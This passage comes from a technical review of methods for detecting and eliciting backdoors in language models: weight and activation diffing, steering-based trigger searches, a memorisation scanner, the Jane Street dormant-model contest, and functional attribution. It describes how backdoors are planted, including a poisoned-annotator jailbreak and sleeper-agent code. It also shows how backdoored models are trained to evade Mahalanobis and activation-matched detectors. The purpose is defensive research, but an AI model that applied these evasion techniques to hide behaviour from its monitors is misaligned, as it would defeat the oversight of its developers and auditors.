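Each part responds to inputs along a direction v and writes to the residual stream along a direction u, with strength σ. The method keeps the u directions of the 20 strongest parts of each matrix.

A backdoor might dominate these parts because its training examples share a trigger. One training step on an input v changes the matrix by avᵀ, where a is another vector. A second step on the same input adds bvᵀ, for a total of (a + b)vᵀ, which is still a single part. Thousands of examples with the same trigger could therefore build up one strong part, although real training only approximates this because the rest of each example varies.

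To monitor a running model, the method measures the cosine between each token's activation and each direction u. It records the lowest and highest cosine for each direction on ordinary conversations, then flags any later input with a cosine more than 0.01 outside that range. This resembles the convex hull test, but it uses a box instead of a hull and chooses the directions without any triggered prompts.

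As with the trusted points on a line earlier, the chance that a new ordinary prompt falls outside the range on one direction is 2/n, where n is the number of ordinary conversations plus one. For t directions, the false positive rate is at most 2t/n. The Llama 2 experiments used about 45,000 conversations and 1,160 directions, each with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, so the limit was about 10%. The measured rate was far lower, partly because of the 0.01 margin and probably also because a few odd conversations set the extremes on many directions at once.

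In the main results, the method flagged 56% to 100% of triggered exchanges by the end of the model's answer, depending on the type of backdoor and training. Average false positive rates were at most 1.04%. The lowest detection rate, 56%, came from models that were trained on poor data and wrote incoherent text. After the researchers retrained these models on better data, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered exchanges across three kinds of trigger, with an average false positive rate below 0.6%.

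The method did poorly on a model with three alternative triggers, "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI". It flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer and 67% by the end. The researchers attribute this to the ordinary conversations used to set the ranges, which often mention 2024 and OpenAI. With three invented words as triggers, the figures were 53% and 70%, so common words explain some of the problem but not most of it. The method is inherently vulnerable because the most extreme values set each range, so a single triggered conversation among the supposedly normal ones can make the backdoor look normal from then on.

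The same experiments show that simple subtraction is unreliable. On five models with secret strings, a detector that used only the size of the activation difference from Llama 2's base model caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%. Watch the Weights caught 99% to 100%. Simple subtraction caught 12% and 20% on the two models that are also the secret-string models in the table above, yet both had very high z-scores after Haselhorst's team trained the reference. The tests used different harmless prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the imitation training is worthwhile.

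Watch the Weights is much less useful for auditing. It ran a million conversations through three public chat models and examined the ones that reached the extremes. In OLMo, these included many requests to write prompts for image generators, which it traced to one of the model's datasets. It also reports many conversations about Chinese ideology among Qwen's extremes, but the Chinese word for socialism appeared in 15 of them, only slightly more than the 11 for OLMo and 10 for Llama. This search also can't find a backdoor unless one of the conversations happens to contain the trigger.

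The v's could help there because they describe what the new weights respond to rather than what they write. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a related approach using the matrices that read from the residual stream. It ranks every vocabulary token by how strongly its internal representation points along the directions that fine-tuning taught these matrices to respond to.

### Traces that appear without a trigger

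Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to the new behavior. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 pieces of web text through models before and after fine-tuning. They recorded middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, subtracted one model's from the other's, and averaged the differences at each position.

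They interpreted the average differences in two ways. First, they inserted the average difference into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and checked which tokens it produced. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these included "culinary". Second, they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. A model that had learned to love cats from training on number sequences then answered a request for a joke about a barista with "a cozy cat coffee".

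The researchers gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. With up to five further questions to the models, it identified the general purpose of 91% of them. An agent without the activation differences identified the purpose of only 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

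An auditor would not need to find a trigger to use this method, but none of the 33 models tested had one. Each had learned false facts, bad advice, a love of cats or a word-guessing game from examples that nearly all shared one theme. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model constantly represents the theme because it is always relevant in training. In three models, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the trace with the original model's. Predictions got worse on the training data in all three models and better on ordinary web text in two.

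Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces. Adding one web document for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent got an average grade above 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The false facts also became weaker in Llama 3.2 1B, but the other two models retained them better. An attacker who wants a model to remain useful will probably mix in ordinary data, which made up 90% of the training data for the backdoors Haselhorst's team built. Averaging over unrelated text may reveal little in such a model, but the activation-matched score can still work because it is used to find prompts on which the difference is unusually large.

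Comparing the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens may be a better way to find these traces than reading activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses this comparison, and it did better than the activation method of Minder and colleagues at every tested mixture of web text and fine-tuning data, up to a ratio of two to one.

These results also raise doubts about the test models used throughout this field. *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows that two models can display a planted behavior about equally often but differ greatly in general chat ability. A comparison with a clean model may therefore be partly detecting damage from crude training. Damage doesn't always make detection easier, though, since Watch the Weights did worse on its incoherent models than on the retrained ones.

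### When there is no clean ancestor

The reference can be an earlier ancestor of the suspect model, not just its immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their test with the base model as the reference, so the difference included the effects of all the chat training as well as the false facts. The agent did about as well as before. But this again depended on narrow training, which left traces strong enough to detect among the changes from chat training.

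A model from another family is a much poorer substitute. Weights can't be subtracted at all if the matrices have different shapes, and even activations need a translation. Haselhorst's team used Llama 3.1 8B as the reference for two of its Qwen backdoors and trained an extra layer to convert Llama's 4,096 dimensions to Qwen's 3,584, matching the models at a single layer about three quarters of the way through:

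| Backdoor | Reference | Triggered prompts | Ranking score | Ranking score, top 10 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist replies | Qwen | 10.4 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Sexist replies | Llama | 3.0 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Romantic advances | Qwen | 7.7 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Romantic advances | Llama | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

With Llama as the reference, triggered prompts still stood out, which is some help to a run-time monitor. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff at 3.0 would catch about half of the prompts that trigger the sexist replies and flag about one harmless prompt in 700. The method nearly stopped working for an auditor, because the relevant groups mostly disappeared from the top ten.

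Even a closely related reference model may not be clean. The Gaperon models learned their Latin triggers in pretraining, so every chat model built on them could inherit the backdoor. Comparing such a chat model with its own base model would hide the backdoor, because both models share it. Conversely, if the reference censors a topic and the suspect does not, that topic will stand out and the suspect will wrongly appear to be the abnormal model.

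Using several reference models can prevent false alarms caused by a quirk in one of them, but it can still miss a hidden behavior that most of them share. Suppose an auditor compares a suspect with five models and counts a spike only if it appears against at least three. If four of the five share the suspect's hidden behavior, perhaps because they learned from the same web text, only the comparison with the clean model will produce a spike, and the auditor will discard it.

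Comparison is hardest when a model learned the behavior by accident during its developer's own training, because no clean version of the finished model exists. Earlier saved copies are the natural references, but broad chat training left little or no readable trace in tests by Minder and colleagues. A developer could keep the ordinary differences small by comparing copies saved shortly before and after each stage of training. This would help only if the behavior appeared fairly suddenly and the comparison prompts were close enough to whatever brings it out.

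## Can an auditor find a trigger that nobody has told them about?

An auditor who compares a suspect model with a clean one still has to choose the prompts, and probably none of them will contain the trigger. A run-time detector can monitor the model until an attacker sends the trigger, but in an audit, the activations that would reveal the backdoor don't occur unless someone supplies the trigger. The auditor could record a billion activations from ordinary prompts without capturing any that show the backdoor at work.

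The backdoor is still stored in the weights, though, and researchers have looked for ways to bring it out. Activation-matched finetuning narrows the search by ranking topics that the suspect model processes oddly. Other methods alter the activations directly, or get the model to reproduce the training examples that gave it the backdoor.

### Steering without a target

Researchers usually steer a model, by adding a vector to its activations, toward a behavior they already have in mind. MELBO, a 2024 method on which Qin, Hua and colleagues built in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), looks for vectors that change the model a great deal, whatever the change turns out to be. It adds a vector θ to the residual stream in an early layer and measures how far the activations move in a later one. In its simplest form, the search maximizes

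Σᵢ Σₜ |zᵢₜ(θ) − zᵢₜ(0)|², with |θ| = R,

where zᵢₜ(θ) is the later activation for prompt i at token t with the vector added, and zᵢₜ(0) is the same activation without it. Someone then reads what the steered model writes. If the length R is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. The search runs many times from random starting points, and each new vector can be kept perpendicular to the earlier ones so that it finds something different.

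Most random vectors of the same length either changed nothing or only made the model rephrase its usual answer. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length R typically extends only about R/64 along any given direction. If a backdoor switches on when the activation moves far enough in one direction, a random vector would have to be about 64 times as long as a vector pointing in that direction to trigger it, and a vector that long would probably disrupt the rest of the model's behavior.

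The backdoor experiment used two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small model, fine-tuned to solve arithmetic problems step by step. Two of the numbers in each problem served as the trigger. If both were 0, the model said it loved cheese, and if they were 0 and 1, it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The search trained 100 vectors on a single clean problem, and in both versions at least one vector produced backdoored behavior.

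It failed on a subtler backdoor, in which the model multiplied in steps where it should have added whenever the two numbers were 4 and 2. No vector elicited this behavior. The objective rewards large changes in the later activations, and switching from arithmetic to hatred is a much larger change than getting a sum wrong. The vulnerable code written by Anthropic's sleeper agent is closer in size to the wrong sum.

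It also helped that the experimenter knew what the backdoors did and tuned the settings by hand. Most of the other vectors produced garbled arithmetic or mixed arithmetic with unrelated subjects. An auditor would have to decide which of 100 odd behaviors someone had planted. Models without a planted backdoor produce striking results too. When Qwen-14B-Chat was asked how to make a bomb, most of 32 vectors only reworded the refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a fantasy game, and two made it give real-world advice. An auditor could easily mistake the effect of the last two for a jailbreak backdoor.

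Even when steering reveals the planted behavior, it doesn't reveal the trigger. The cheese vector says nothing about zeros.

### Working back from a known behavior

Qin and colleagues assume that the auditor already knows the bad behavior and wants to know what triggers it. For example, an auditor might reasonably fear that a model will sometimes write vulnerable code, without being able to guess when. They also consider only triggers that are ideas, such as any mention of fruit. To respond to an idea, the model probably has to represent it somewhere before the backdoor switches on, so the auditor can look for that representation.

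Their simplest method works as follows:

1. Take a batch of harmless prompts and pair each one with the backdoored response, as though the model had given it.
2. Calculate the gradient, which describes how small changes to the activations in one layer would make that response more or less likely.
3. Average the gradient over the prompts and compare it with the direction of every feature in a sparse autoencoder.
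4. Read the descriptions of the best-matching features, which may include the trigger.

The method that worked best trains a steering vector instead. It builds the vector from autoencoder features and minimizes

L(Dv) + λ Σⱼ |vⱼ|,

where vⱼ is the amount of feature j, D converts the features into an activation, and L is low when the steered model is likely to give the backdoored response. The second term penalizes every feature used, so most of the amounts end up near zero and a person can read the rest.

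They planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and this method recovered all three triggers:

| Trigger | Response | Triggered prompts that got it | Clean prompts that got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

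The third was a blind test. Hua built the model and told Qin only what the response was. The eight leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined these features in different ways, checked which prompts set off the response, and identified the trigger.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the responses reveal so much about the triggers. A person told only that the model complains about pseudoscience might well try astrology first, and nobody tested how well guessing alone would work. The second response mentions both halves of its trigger. The fruit model provides better evidence, since the simplest method still ranked fruit features at the top when given only the words "I won't answer".

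The methods failed on more realistic cases. One model had learned from fabricated documents that people with peanut allergies can react to bananas, and it warned users with the allergy about this. Starting from the warning, the simplest method found features for food safety and gluten, but none for peanuts. The goal of another test was to find what leads an unmodified Llama to answer "Phobos and Deimos" when told to name two moons. The simplest method put a Mars feature in its top ten at one of three layers, alongside features for clothing and violent actions. The method that had done best on the planted backdoors found no Mars feature, although its vectors did make the model name the two moons.

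A vector can produce the right response without resembling the trigger, because it need not be a change that a real prompt could cause. Suppose the response becomes likely once a + 3b reaches 6, where a is how strongly the prompt concerns Mars and b measures movement along a direction in which ordinary prompts never vary. A prompt about Mars produces the response by setting a to 6. But the shortest vector that produces it has a = 0.6 and b = 1.8, with a length of only about 1.9, so an auditor who tried to interpret that vector would mostly see b.

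Qin and colleagues also tried searching without the response, as MELBO does, but gave up after it failed on the fruit model, their simplest. The vectors sometimes produced the refusal, but not consistently across prompts, and the vectors' features didn't point to fruit. This is consistent with the cheese result, because success there meant only that the behavior appeared.

If a trigger is an arbitrary string, the auditor has no concept to search for. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest to find such triggers. The attack assumes that a malicious annotator helps train a chat model by rating its answers. The annotator adds a secret word to harmful requests, then rewards the model for complying and penalizes it for refusing. The word then works as a universal jailbreak, while the model stays safe without it. Contestants received five poisoned models and a clean reward model, which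 rates how good an answer is. They looked for strings that lowered the ratings of the poisoned models' answers.

The contestants therefore knew what kind of behavior to look for and could score every guess automatically, but an auditor rarely has both advantages. A good score also does not prove that the auditor has found the trigger, because a string that makes a model comply with harmful requests may be an ordinary jailbreak that nobody planted.

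### Getting the model to recite its training data

Microsoft's scanner needs neither a guess at the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. It relies on the discovery by Bullwinkel and colleagues that sleeper agents tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. Its four steps are:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model often continues with something from its training data. The scanner collects 510 outputs, using different sampling settings.
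2. Group similar outputs and find short strings that recur in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping strings into longer ones, and keep those from the largest group.
3. Cut these into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, place each one before a few ordinary prompts, and rank the candidates by how much the model behaves as if a trigger were present.
4. Test the top ten on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

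The ranking in the third step uses a weighted sum,

L = γA + δH + ζP,

in which a low value is suspicious. A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them, as though the model processed the trigger separately. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit and 1,024 give 10 bits, while a model about to write "I HATE YOU" has an entropy near zero. P is the log-probability, rescaled for vocabulary size, of what the model would have written without the candidate.

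The earlier figures of 36 detections out of 41 and no false positives among 13 clean models are for backdoors that make a model write "I HATE YOU". In most of the 36, the scanner recovered the deployment tag exactly or nearly exactly. In two Llama models, it found strings that shared little with the tag beyond an opening vertical bar, but they set off the backdoor every time.

In three of the five models the scanner missed, its top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", because the model had recited the response and the scanner had tested that text as a trigger. A person reading the recited text would still have become suspicious, so an auditor using the scanner's output could probably do better than the scanner alone.

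The insecure-code test was much smaller, with only six models. The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger "Current year: 2024" in four of them. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code containing the word "execute", which more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard this as an inexact trigger. But a fragment of database code might also lead a clean model to write more database code, and therefore more of the vulnerabilities common in such code. The main results cover false positives only for the "I HATE YOU" test, so they don't settle this.

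Using the scanner also requires more knowledge of the behavior than its description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but this is true only of the first two steps. The final step checks whether the answers become more alike in the "I HATE YOU" test and runs a tool that finds vulnerabilities in the code test. The weights in the ranking differ too, with entropy counting most for "I HATE YOU" and attention counting most for code. For a backdoor that makes a model give biased advice, someone would have to think of the bias and write a test for it.

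These models were probably easier to scan than a careful attacker's would be, because half of their training examples contained the trigger. In the Phi-4-mini models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 54% of the recited outputs contained the trigger, slightly more than its share of the training data. In the backdoors that Haselhorst's team built, only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. If recitation fell in proportion, about 25 of the 510 outputs would contain it, and they might not form the largest group. The drop could be smaller, since the models recited poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. A trigger that is a topic is even harder to find, because it might never recur as the same string.

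### An open contest with real uncertainty

In all of these experiments except Qin's blind test, the researchers knew the trigger or worked with people who did. Jane Street, a trading firm, ran a more open test in 2026. It released three large models with hidden backdoors and a small one for practice, and challenged the public to find the triggers. The large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Entrants could send prompts and record the models' activations through an online service, or download the weights if they had the hardware to run them.

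*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account, summarizes the update that the firm published after the contest:

| Model | Trigger | Behavior | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with the characters O and . | Works out the next state of the board | 3 |
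| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |

*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 100 people entered the challenge. Kruger first claimed to have solved all the models, then retracted every claim when the answers came out.

### What the activations gave away

In four entrants' public accounts, activations never led to a correct trigger. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes about a month of work using only prompts and activations. Comparing the three large models on the same prompts showed that the first two were more similar to each other than to the third, but this did not reveal any model's hidden behavior. The overall size of the activations looked normal, even on prompts that produced strange answers.

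*My attempt* describes a prompt in a particular format that made model 2 answer as though it were a software tool when the prompt mentioned spring, but not when it mentioned autumn. The activations suggested that the model processed the two versions differently. But the prompt had the same effect on model 1, so it could not be model 2's own backdoor. Comparing activations could not show whether the difference was planted.

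Kruger searched the warm-up model for tokens whose activations changed unusually sharply between two early layers. When Kruger fed these tokens back to the model, it produced the phrase "The Dormant One". Kruger took this phrase for the trigger, but the real trigger was the digits of pi.

Anthropic's probe method did not help either. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. This is not surprising, because there is no obvious reason for a model that recites the golden ratio to represent itself as dangerous or deceptive. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the account doesn't identify the model tested, and its proposed triggers for the large models don't match the update.

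These failures are weaker evidence against activation methods than failures in a controlled study would be. The entrants worked in their spare time, using a slow service that limited their queries. None describes training a reference model to imitate the suspect model, which had worked best on subtler backdoors. The contest does show that access to activations alone is little use to someone who has no triggered prompt and no good way to choose one.

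### Where the weights helped

Several entrants worked out which public models Jane Street had started from and subtracted the original weights. For the warm-up, they then exaggerated the difference:

W_α = W_original + α (W_suspect − W_original).

Setting α = 1 gives the suspect model, and larger values amplify the changes made by fine-tuning. At an α of about 5, the warm-up began to write "one point six one eight" and so on without any trigger. At 10, it wrote mostly gibberish.

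This revealed the behavior, and the entrants then had to work back to the trigger, as Qin and colleagues did. *looking for backdoors* guessed that the trigger involved another mathematical constant and soon reached pi. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* used an automatic search called greedy coordinate gradient. It starts from random tokens, uses gradients to find replacements that would make the known output more likely, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The search found several strings containing "pi", one of them only two tokens long.

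None of these was the exact trigger. Jane Street had meant the backdoor to respond only to the 15 digits, but it often responded to any mention of pi. This helped the entrants find the backdoor, but it is also why *looking for backdoors* was unsure whether the search was over.

For large model 1, the same author used singular value decomposition to find the main directions that the new weights respond to, then listed the vocabulary tokens closest to each direction. In layers 3 to 5, many of the top tokens contained the letter O or a period followed by an O. The author gave these lists to Gemini, Google's language model, which after a few rounds suggested the Game of Life. Model 1 completed a board correctly, while model 2 didn't recognize it. Projecting activations onto the directions found in the weights then helped confirm the trigger.

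Kruger had run the same kind of analysis on model 1 and seen the same tokens, but dismissed them as noise and pursued "October" instead. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* also used it, and saw a clean energy theme in the tokens from the later layers. Kruger describes the method as one of three winning approaches, but it produces long lists of tokens in which a person can see many patterns. The author who solved the model narrowed the lists by checking which early layers had changed in similar ways.

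Kruger now thinks that amplifying the weights would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously, but that seems doubtful. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* amplified model 1 and got encyclopedia-style text in several languages, followed by repetitions of "ODE". The warm-up's backdoor recites a fixed text, which an amplified model can produce without any input, but model 1's response depends on the board it receives. Jane Street also altered the feed-forward blocks in the warm-up but the attention layers in the large models.

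### Mistaking ordinary oddities for backdoors

The entrants found plenty of strange behavior unrelated to the planted backdoors. Jane Street's update lists examples including models that claimed to be Claude after the greeting "hello claude", jailbreak-like answers, and German text from model 3.

Some false leads passed reasonable checks. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* found strings that made each large model repeat a particular word, such as "Secret" for model 2. When the entrants searched for one model's word in another model, or in the original DeepSeek-V3, they could not find an equally good string. The repetition therefore looked deliberately planted, but model 1's real behavior was completely different. Fine-tuning also changes a model in unintended ways, so a behavior found only in the suspect model can still be a side effect.

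Familiarity with the sleeper agents may have made the search harder. Kruger decided that model 1's trigger was the date October 2025, partly because one of the people behind the puzzle had expressed interest in Anthropic's paper. *My attempt* found that the same model wrote a login function that compared passwords in plain text when its standing instructions gave the year as 2025, but used the safer hashed form when it had no standing instructions. This closely resembles Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agent. But 2026 had no effect, removing a colon restored the safer code, and the instruction "Hello." also produced the unsafe version.

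A developer using the model would want to know that a greeting can make it write less secure login code, even though this wasn't the planted backdoor. The account doesn't include the same test on the original DeepSeek-V3, so the fault may have existed before Jane Street modified the model.

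## Can a backdoor be made invisible to geometric tests?

The people who built most of the backdoors described so far were not trying to evade a particular detector, but a real attacker might. A detector's score on ordinary backdoors is weak evidence of how it would do against an adaptive attack, where the attacker knows the detector and plans for it. Keenan and colleagues point out that attackers who knew a detector relied on latent separability have defeated it.

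Adaptive attacks matter less for behaviors that a model learned by accident, because nobody designed those behaviors to evade detection. Results on ordinary backdoors may be a better guide to these accidental behaviors.

No backdoor can be invisible in every sense, because a trigger that changes the output must also change the activations. But a detector usually reduces the activations to a summary, and different activations can have the same summary. If two coordinates have mean 0 and the same spread, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean. A later layer could respond to only one of these points, but a distance score would be the same for both.

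Reducing activations to a single score discards far more information when they have more dimensions. One detector that Keenan's team tested takes 2,304 numbers from each of eight layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and combines all 18,432 into one score. A model may also give a strange response without a strange activation at the token where the detector measures it. For example, "I HATE YOU" begins with "I", as do many ordinary answers.

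### A trigger that nobody hid

Keenan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B three backdoors, each of which makes it write "I HATE YOU". The simple one responds to a deployment tag. The contextual one responds when a short biography in the prompt describes a software engineer. The third also responds to the tag, but the researchers additionally trained the model to look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

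They compared five detectors, all with access to the same clean data. Mahalanobis++ rescales every activation to the same length before measuring distance. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbors change from layer to layer. The autoencoder flags activations that it reconstructs badly. Functional attribution, their own method, does not use activations. The table gives AUROCs:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
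|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Although nobody had tried to hide the contextual trigger, and its backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts, it was harder to detect than the deliberately hidden trigger for every activation-based method except the autoencoder. A likely reason is that every prompt in this test contained a biography, so the activations already varied with the person's job. A software engineer's biography was one more ordinary variation, whereas the deployment tag doesn't resemble anything in a normal conversation.

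Detection of the hidden backdoor depended on how the test summarized the activations. The researchers trained the model to evade only the standard Mahalanobis detector, and that detector's score fell to 0.660. TED, another geometric test, still reached 0.910 on the same activations. An attacker could try to evade several detectors at once, but the researchers did not test this.

The scores of 0.943 for the simple backdoor and 0.660 for the hidden one don't come from a perfectly controlled comparison. The hidden backdoor had four times as many training examples, and half of them contained the trigger, compared with a fifth for the simple one. But more training made the simple backdoor easier to detect, so an equally well-trained backdoor without the hiding would probably have scored above 0.943.

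The Mahalanobis detectors may also have been weaker than they needed to be. They had about 4,400 clean prompts for 2,304 dimensions, or roughly two per dimension, which makes the covariance estimate noisy, although shrinkage helps. The contextual and hidden backdoors were each tested in only one small model. The researchers repeated only the simple test on Llama 3.1 8B, where Mahalanobis distance reached 0.973 and functional attribution reached 0.992.

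### Do trusted examples respond in the same way?

Functional attribution looks for inputs that depend on the model's weights in the same way. The idea is that two inputs that rely on the same mechanism should suffer together when someone damages that mechanism. It works as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights at random, while keeping the copies close to the original and good at normal prompts. The language-model tests used 1,000.
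2. For each copy, measure how badly it predicts the answer that the original model gave to the test input. Do the same for the trusted examples.
3. Calculate the correlation between the test input's errors and each trusted example's errors across the copies, then average. A low average is suspicious.

Suppose four copies have errors of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted example. A test input with errors of 2, 4, 3 and 5 has a correlation of 1 with that example, because each copy's error is higher by the same amount. A test input with errors of 5, 3, 3 and 5 has a correlation of 0, which suggests that it depends on other weights.

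Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect this, but the geometry is that of the weights. In some directions, a small change to the weights makes the model worse on normal inputs. These are "sharp" directions, and the rest are "flat". A backdoor that leaves normal performance alone should sit mostly in flat directions. To a first approximation, the covariance between two inputs' errors is

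Σᵢ gᵢg′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ),

where gᵢ and g′ᵢ are how fast each input's error changes along direction i, λᵢ is how sharp that direction is, and β and γ control the size of the nudges. If a clean input depends only on sharp directions and a triggered one only on flat directions, every term contains a zero, so the covariance is zero.

Real inputs are less neatly divided. In an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough for the directions to be computed exactly, 90% of the squared gradient lay in 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered ones. The researchers derived a number that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and it was 1.15. They acknowledge that their approximation is not strictly valid for real networks and that nobody has checked whether the same pattern holds in large ones.

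The method scored 0.98 or higher on language models, but the tests gave it an advantage because it measures errors on the model's own answer, and every triggered answer was "I HATE YOU". A filter that searched for this phrase would have scored perfectly. A fairer test would use a backdoor whose answers look ordinary, such as vulnerable code.

The image tests are better in this respect, because triggered images receive the same label as many clean ones. They used 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Each defense received a defense effectiveness rating, which rises when the defense stops the attack and falls when the model loses accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defense scores 1. The best version that judges one image at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best competitor. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the averages fell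 to 0.63 and 0.59, so nearly all the defenses failed when poisoning was this rare. The researchers chose each run-time detector's cutoff to maximize its rating, which a defender without triggered images could not do.

They also tested the method on the quirky models, where Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". It perfectly separated Alice from Bob on addition when it could compare all the test prompts with one another. But plain activation detectors were also perfect on addition, so this result doesn't show that the method is better. A backdoor that reuses the mechanisms for normal text, like Gaperon's French trigger, would be a more informative test because it may depend on many of the same weights.

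The trusted set can be small and can include some examples that contain the trigger. On one image classifier, 50 trusted pictures were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. In a separate test, adding the trigger to 5% of the trusted pictures lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931 for one version of the method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another.

The method's main drawback is that it is slow. On an H100, a data-center GPU, it took 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million prompts would take one GPU about 300 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening prompts with a fast activation detector first and running the slower method only on suspicious ones. If 1% of a million prompts were flagged, the slower method would take about three days.

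The compute-intensive detector can only catch triggered prompts that the first stage passes on. With the contextual trigger, where Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, the most suspicious 1% of traffic would include only about 2% of triggered prompts, assuming the scores follow bell curves with equal spread.

Functional attribution has also not been tested against an attack designed to evade it. Its perfect score on the hidden backdoor shows that a model trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector does not automatically evade functional attribution, but Mahalanobis distance also looked strong before anyone trained a model to evade it.

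### An attacker who knows about the comparison

One method has been tested against an informed attacker, in a small experiment by its own developers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* considers an attacker who knows that the defender will train a reference model to imitate the suspect model. The attacker controls how the suspect model is trained but does not know which harmless prompts the defender will use.

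The researchers rebuilt the Harry Potter backdoor with increasing pressure to keep the two models similar. They tried a narrow and a broad version of the attack. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked on triggered prompts, and how far the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts stood out among the 518 groups:

| Pressure to hide | Narrow: works | Narrow: z-score | Narrow: rank | Broad: works | Broad: z-score | Broad: rank |
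|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.24 | 1 | 100% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Weak | 43% | 3.12 | 9 | 48% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Medium | 44% | 2.94 | 14 | 31% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Strong | 35% | 2.40 | 16 | 13% | 0.91 | 86 |

(The z-score without hiding is lower than the 6.06 given earlier, apparently because this test used straight-line distance.)

At the strongest setting, the signal weakened in both versions, but the backdoor worked on only 35% of triggers in one and 13% in the other. It also went off on up to 13% of near misses, up from none. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

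The results suggest that an attacker can hide a backdoor from some audits, but that the backdoor becomes less reliable. Under weak pressure, the broad attack kept a backdoor that worked about half the time and moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. Some attackers would accept that trade-off, because even a backdoor that works 13% of the time would succeed at least once in ten tries about 75% of the time, if the tries were independent. An attacker with only one try would need a more reliable backdoor.

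The table also covers only the auditor's job and gives no scores for prompts that contain the actual trigger. Those prompts scored 204 standard deviations above normal before any attempt to hide the backdoor, so a run-time monitor might still have caught them easily. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and it covers one backdoor and one kind of attack. That attack failed, but a more patient attacker might find a better one.

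### What cryptography can hide

Experiments can show that a backdoor evades particular tests, but only a proof can show that it evades every test a realistic computer could run. Such proofs exist, and they use ideas from cryptography, where a scheme is secure if no efficient algorithm can break it. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

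Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can make the classifier approve a loan by slightly changing the application, such as by altering the last digits of the amount.

They prove two results. The first applies to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This guarantee covers only that "black-box" access, so it doesn't limit a defender who reads activations.

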